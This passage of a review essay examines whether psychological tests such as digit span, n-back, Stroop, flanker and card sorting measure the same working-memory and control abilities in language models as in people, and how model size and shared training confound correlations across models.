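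The schema method also runs the model more than once, so a fair baseline would let a model draft an answer, compare it with the example and revise it, without any mention of schemas. In a ten-question test, Chen and colleagues found that their method usually produced shorter final answers, but they didn't count the tokens used to build the schema.

Other systems keep schemas in a database. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) turns long solutions into short "skill cards" and gives a model the relevant ones, so that it needn't reason from scratch. The memory system in *Pre-Storage Reasoning for Episodic Memory* (2025) updates what it stores about a user through six kinds of change taken from schema theory, such as adding a detail or reorganising the whole. Both could be useful, and skill cards may reduce the work a model does. But the cards are more like a student's revision notes than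 what the student has learned, because the knowledge they add is gone if someone deletes them.

The word "schema" can also become too broad to test. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a schema as the framework that captures how a model activates and organises its knowledge. They prove that errors depend on the mismatch between the schema a task needs and the one its wording evokes. The proof assumes that a model's processing can be divided into two steps, from question to schema and from schema to answer. Almost any intermediate set of activations could fit that description, so the proof doesn't show that models have schemas in the psychological sense.

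Written guidance can be used to test for an expertise-reversal effect, in which worked examples would help weak models and harm strong ones. Chen and colleagues report larger gains for smaller models, which is the expected direction. But in their early tests with similar examples, the schema method lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.3 points in chemistry and raised it by 4.7 in physics. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that worked examples still helped models trained to reason and reduced their overthinking.

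Comparing small models with large ones is also a poor match for the human effect, in which the same people stop benefiting from help as they learn. A closer test would give the same worked examples to one model at several points in its training.

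## Whether cognitive tasks measure the same abilities in models as in people

Psychologists mainly use digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat, as a sign of a broader ability. They do so because people who do well on one working-memory test tend to do well on others, and on tests of attention and reasoning. These correlations are part of working memory's nomological network. If the same scores aren't correlated across language models, a model's digit span may show only that it can copy digits.

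*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human findings. Psychologists count working memory as one of three executive functions, the abilities people use to direct their own thinking. The other two are attentional control, which lets people ignore distractions and hold back automatic responses, and cognitive flexibility, which lets them adapt when the rules change. People who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others, but psychologists can still distinguish the three using tests.

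### Good memory and poor control

Researchers have sometimes assumed that these relations hold in models. *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2024) used the n-back task to look for limits on what models can do. Larger models still had trouble with the harder versions, and the researchers concluded that models need fundamentally better planning and search to reason on their own. But a low n-back score can also come from misunderstanding the task or from interference between letters, so it is weak evidence about reasoning.

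De Langis and colleagues tested the relations more directly. They gave six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters several tests of working memory and one test each of attentional control and cognitive flexibility. They varied the wording and layout of the prompts, and took rough human scores from earlier studies.

| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
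| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember digits while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting | 12–32% | 77% |

In the flanker task, the model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the others. X and C require one answer, and B and V another, so in "B B C B B" the outer letters go with the wrong answer. With two possible answers, an accuracy of 40–60% is about what guessing would give.

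The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures flexibility. The person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and works out the correct rule by being told "right" or "wrong" after each match. The rule then changes without warning. The six models scored close to the 33% expected from picking one of the three rules at random, so they had hardly learned from the feedback. Explaining a strategy in the prompt raised the best score only to about 50%.

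De Langis and colleagues conclude that, unlike in people, large memory capacity in models isn't associated with better control. But they don't report a correlation between the two, and the averages can't show whether one exists. Even if every model beat people at memory and did worse than them at card sorting, the models with the best memory could still be the best at sorting.

Their published scores weakly support that. Across the six models, backward digit span and card sorting correlate at 0.32 with the original prompt, 0.74 with the strategy added, and 0.32 with the strategy under headings. Six models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero. The small sample also makes the correlation they do report, 0.82 between parameter count and average span, imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.98.

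Poor control also depends on the model. In the same study, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason got 91% of the conflicting flanker items right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. Reasoning barely improved card sorting, but newer models do much better at it. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the best ones matched or exceeded people on the text version of card sorting. The human comparison group had only 11 people.

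Haznitrama and colleagues also used a search game in which a player opens boxes to find a token and must avoid boxes already ruled out. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of earlier moves. Some models did badly even with the record, which the researchers interpret as difficulty manipulating information rather than remembering it. But models did worst when they were shown pictures of the boxes. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, so the difficulty may have been in reading the picture.

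### The same effects with different errors

In the broadest comparison, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 tasks to 54 open models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The tasks cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for events and sources, social reasoning, and metacognition (knowledge of one's own knowledge). The human results for each task come from the study that supplied it.

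| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits forwards, correct | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Three digits backwards, correct | 96.1% | 61.1% |
| 2-back, "match" to ordinary non-matches | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop, correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop, correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| False recognition of related words | 76.5% | 45.1% |
| False-belief stories, correct | 98.3% | 77.2% |

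The digit results are the hardest to reconcile with a human-like memory store. Reversing a list is harder than repeating it for both people and models. But a person who can repeat nine digits can easily reverse three, and a store with room for nine items has room for three. The models only had to copy the visible digits to repeat them, but they needed an extra operation to reverse them.

The n-back results show that an effect can go in the same direction in models and people without establishing that the task measures the same ability in both. Like people, models responded "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matches. But they also responded "match" to about a third of the ordinary non-matches, and their "match" rates for true matches and lures differed by only 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people.

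The models Gong tested wrongly accepted a median of only 4% of ordinary non-matches, perhaps because the prompts included solved examples and the correct earlier answers. Hou and colleagues gave the models no practice and left each model's earlier answers in its context, so some models may have misunderstood the task or copied their own mistakes, as in Hu and Lewis's experiments.

To reduce this problem, Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the models that met a minimum standard on each task. On the n-back task, a model passed if it responded "match" to real matches reliably more often than to non-matches. The excess of false alarms was just as large among the 32 models that passed. But the standard was low, and 19 of the 32 still scored below 60% when matches and non-matches counted equally.

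In the text version of the Stroop task, a label gives the colour, and the model has to name that colour while ignoring the word. When the word and the label conflicted, models answered with the word 38% of the time and people 4%. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that answered directly, conflict reduced performance by only 4 points more than it did in people, a difference that could be due to chance. The large average effect therefore comes mainly from smaller models.

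Other researchers have given models the Stroop task with longer lists. According to PsyPost, one of them, Suketu Patel, said they chose the task because models depend on the transformer's attention mechanism, while human attention also includes executive control. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words. A model can also lose its place in a long list, so this drop alone doesn't show that GPT-4o failed to suppress reading the words.

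The false memory test uses lists of related words. After studying "bed", "rest" and "tired", for example, people often believe that they also saw "sleep". In people, the false recognition rate was 46 points higher for related new words than for unrelated ones, but in models it was only 16 points higher. Among the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from new ones, the gap between models and people shrank to 6 points and was no longer reliable. The full set of 54 models had seemed less prone to false memories partly because many of them were bad at the task.

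In another test, people heard the same 16 words five times. They recalled about seven the first time and more each time after that. Models recalled 13.5 the first time because they could still read the list. They didn't improve after that, but this isn't evidence of whether they can learn.

### Confidence and bets

The two metacognition tasks show that results can depend heavily on the form of the answer. In one, people and models answered questions and rated their confidence. Hou and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.71 and models 0.57.

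When the researchers used the probability each model assigned to its answer instead of its stated rating, the score was 0.76 in the 41 models with enough data, slightly above people's. The activations evidently carried information about which answers were right, but the stated ratings left much of it out, so the models appeared to have poor self-knowledge when judged by those ratings.

In the other task, models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time but always bet one sweet. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels. Of the 51 models retested, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The bets therefore mostly measured a preference for a label, which is an auxiliary task demand, rather than metacognition.

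On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models scored over one human standard deviation from the human average. The differences from people didn't shrink consistently as models grew, but only nine of the models that answered without reasoning first had at least 27 billion parameters, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. Three of the 54 models reasoned before answering, and only those three separated matches from lures better than people did. The researchers didn't give people the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from changes to the tasks, such as removing the time limits, which makes several of them easier.

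### Whether working-memory tasks belong together

A group of tasks could measure one ability in models even if models do the tasks differently from people and make different errors. Hou and colleagues therefore looked at how scores on the tasks varied together across the 54 models.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation. Two combinations explained more variation than expected by chance. The first accounted for 39% of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count, so it largely measured model size. The second contrasted the n-back and flanker tasks with betting and list learning. It changed considerably when the researchers resampled the model families, and they don't give it a psychological name.

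They then tested whether the psychological groups help to predict scores. If working memory is a distinct ability in models, a model's results on the two digit and letter span tasks should help predict its n-back score, even for someone who already knows how good the model is in general. For each family, the researchers fitted the prediction to the other families in two ways:

1. from the model's general level, based on the other 12 tasks
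2. from its general level and its average on the other tasks in the same group.

Adding each task's psychological group reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. The researchers also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15% of these did at least as well as the psychological grouping, so it had no reliable advantage.

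Hou and colleagues checked whether the tests could detect real groups by simulating scores with groups about as strong as those in human data. The psychological grouping beat at least 95% of random groupings in 97 of 100 simulations, but the interval for the reduction in error excluded zero in only 26. The comparison with random groupings is therefore much better evidence that models lack groups this strong than the interval is.

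The direct comparison with people is less clear. In one study, 345 people did five of the tasks. In people, correlations between tasks from the same group were on average 0.16 higher than those between tasks from different groups, while in models they were 0.02 lower. The uncertainty is large enough that the true difference between people and models could be zero. Digit span and the n-back task correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, although the models' scores were very consistent.

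Digit span and Stroop accuracy showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in another group of people. This also counts against a simple separation between memory and control in models. The human correlation may be low partly because the Stroop task ranks individuals unreliably. A task can produce an effect in nearly everyone, as the Stroop task does, and still be poor at ranking them, and an unreliable ranking won't correlate strongly with anything.

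### Why 54 models are not like 54 people

The other part of the explanation is that models vary in size, which affects almost every test. Suppose two tasks measure entirely separate abilities, but larger models do better on both. If size contributes variation σ² to each score and everything else contributes independent variation ε², the scores have a correlation of

r = σ² / (σ² + ε²)

With σ² = 0.64 and ε² = 0.36, the correlation is 0.64, although model size is the only thing that affects performance on both tasks. If the researcher picks models with half the spread of sizes, σ² falls to 0.16 and the correlation to 0.31, without any change in how the models work.

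Samples of people can have a similar problem. Among children aged four to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, so psychologists compare children of the same age or adjust for age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers have applied statistical methods for measuring human abilities to models without adjusting for size, so the "abilities" they extract are often stand-ins for parameter count.

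Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed 156 models and found that one factor, which they call general capability, explained 75% of the variation across ten standard benchmarks. It resembles general intelligence in people, since those who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. But a factor like this could appear simply because the sample mixes small, old models with large, new ones. It also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that each model's scores varied widely between cognitive functions.

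Removing the effect of size and treating only the remainder as ability would be a mistake, because extra parameters may be what gives a language model the ability. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities produce scores, with some measurement error. Applying it to results from a public leaderboard removed the dominant factor that had served as a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on held-out tests better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every score, the share of variation explained by their first component fell from 39% to 27%.

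Unlike most people in a psychology study, models are also related to each other. Developers make families of models from the same design and training data, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. For example, two developers might each make ten versions of a model, and the second might happen to use more arithmetic and more poetry in training. Arithmetic and poetry scores would then correlate strongly across the 20 models, but this would be only one comparison between two developers. Hou and colleagues therefore resampled whole families, although models in different families may still share much of their training text.

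A strong correlation between tasks may reflect model size or shared training, while a weak one may result from choosing models that are too similar. A better sample would contain models that differ in one planned respect, such as how much training they had in updating lists. Researchers could then check whether training on one working-memory task improves performance on other working-memory tasks more than on unrelated ones.

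### Predicting people without resembling them

A model can be useful for studying human memory even if its own memory works differently, just as a teacher can often predict which words a class will forget without forgetting any of them.

Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, tested whether models can make predictions of this kind about sentences that initially mislead readers, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", where most readers first take "wine" to be what Bill drinks. The sentence before it either fitted ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or didn't ("Bill likes to play golf"). GPT-4 rated how related the two sentences were and how memorable the second one was. It gave 100 ratings of each kind for each of 90 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same task.

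The researchers then had 85 people read some of the pairs and gave them a surprise test on recognising the misleading sentences without their contexts. People remembered the sentences better after a fitting context, and both models had rated them as more memorable in that condition. When the context didn't fit, the models gave higher memorability ratings to pairs that were somewhat more related, and people recognised the sentences from those pairs better. When the context fitted, this relation was weaker in the models and absent in people.

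The result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "large language models predict human memory". The models correctly predicted which of two conditions would be easier, but the paper doesn't report how well their ratings predicted memory for individual sentences. A model could produce the main result just by giving higher ratings to pairs that made sense together. Ulakci et al. accept that the models have no human-like memory system and attribute the match to patterns in language that also affect what people remember.

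*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than specialised psychological models did. Binz and colleagues see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

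Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, reply that a good fit to people's choices doesn't show that Centaur reaches them in the same way. They report that Centaur could recall lists of up to 256 digits, far more than people can hold in memory. Training on human choices pushes a model to reproduce them in similar experiments, but it pushes the model toward a human-like memory limit only if that limit affects those choices. Centaur could predict what people will do in a new kind of memory test only if it had learned the limit or something that behaves like it.
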